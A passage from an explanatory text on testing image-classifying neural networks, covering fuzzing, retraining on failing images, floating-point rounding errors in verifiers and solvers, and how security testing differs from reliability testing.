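Some of the slowdown, however, comes from picking transformations at random. Even if every mutation caused an error, their fuzzer would need about 16,000 picks on average to try all 1,988 transformations at least once. To reduce the slowdown, they stop using a transformation once it has caused an error, which also prevents repeated picks. In most cases, the fuzzer then found all of them in fewer than 4,000 mutations. The rule is useful whatever the cause of the slowdown, though two transformations may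 still expose the same weakness.

Redundant failures can also make repairs worse. Yuan and colleagues trained each network further on all the failing images with their correct labels. The average training error fell, but it rose for about 30% of the transformations. These transformations had produced few failing images, so they had little influence on the average. Yuan and colleagues describe the networks as more fragile to these transformations, but acknowledge that a higher training error doesn't always lead to more wrong labels.

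They also measured wrong labels by applying each transformation at random. For the transformation that caused the most errors on each network, fine-tuning raised the error rate from 81.2% to 93.0% on average, with increases in seven of the eight networks. When they gave every transformation equal weight in the fine-tuning, the average fell to 62.3%. All the networks fine-tuned in this way kept their accuracy on ordinary test images. A developer who retrains on a fuzzer's output should therefore group the failures first.

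### Why a solver's answer has to be run

A solver can also report a label flip that doesn't happen, because its formulas usually ignore the rounding in the network's software. Even the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The solution (0.75, 0.45) for the two-neuron network failed because of a rounding error of this size.

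Approximated functions can cause larger errors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) evaluates eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. One verifier, CBMC, correctly reported 305 violations and wrongly reported 121 when it had no model of the mathematics library. With a model based on a real library's code, it wrongly reported 25. PyCT has a similar weakness in attention layers, where it treats the exponentials as constants.

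Rounding can also hide flips from a verifier. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, set out to find images for which a verifier's proof of robustness was wrong. They used MIPVerify, which turns the network into a mixed-integer program, and worked in three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that no flip exists within the budget.
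2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed image that comes closest to a flip.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of that image, keeping those that bring the real network closer to a flip.

They tried this on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and found a flip in 82 of the 320 cases. On CIFAR-10, a fast method for graphics cards gave 25 flips, while another method on the same card gave six. The weights were the same, so whether an input is adversarial can depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

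Jia and Rinard chose images whose robustness MIPVerify could only just prove, and ordinary images are much less exposed to rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined a certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant to guarantee robustness. On three normally trained networks, rounding broke the certifier's guarantees only for perturbation budgets of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual budgets, a PGD search found no perturbation that changed the prediction for any certified test image.

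An attacker who can choose the weights has more options. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in an MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the large numbers magnify the rounding errors. The network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images, but for 24 of them a perturbation within the budget changed the predicted class. The same trick broke 7.9% of the guarantees for a CIFAR-10 network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. These networks misled every verifier in the study.

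Concolic testing handles rounding well because it runs every candidate. If the solver's formulas are slightly wrong, the run exposes the false flip with little computation. A verifier can check its counterexamples in the same way, but it can't check a proof by running one input.

The run that checks an input has to use the same software that people will use, and an image should first be rounded to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary file. Even then, some results will depend on the machine. The 2026 verification competition checked counterexamples on a fixed software version and platform, with no tolerance for rounding error. Ladner and colleagues note that this makes the verdicts reproducible, but that borderline cases could still get a different verdict on another version or platform.

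A rerun also can't show that the new label is wrong. In the PyCT experiments by Hong and colleagues, some of the confirmed flips may have changed a wrong label to the right one.

### Attacks and everyday errors

In a security test, the tester assumes that someone will choose the input to fool the network. One flip is enough, even if no camera would ever produce the image, as long as the flip stays within a budget small enough to preserve the right label. A flip that depends on rounding counts too if the attacker can find out which software the target uses. Tramèr and colleagues' digits suggest a different attack, which a search for label flips would miss. Someone could alter a digit on a cheque so that people read a new amount while the bank's network still reads the old one.

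Reliability testing is about errors in normal use, so a failing input has to be plausible as well as correctly labelled. Riccio and Tonella consider small pixel changes more relevant to security than to reliability, because such patterns rarely arise in practice unless the camera is faulty. A solver that changes one pixel to an exact value may find a real adversarial input that no user will encounter. A developer of a traffic sign classifier would find ten errors caused by fog or glare more useful than a thousand such inputs.

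A developer can estimate how many of the images are real failures by having people label a random sample. If a fuzzer reports 10,000 flips, labeling 100 of them gives the share of genuine errors to within about ten percentage points.
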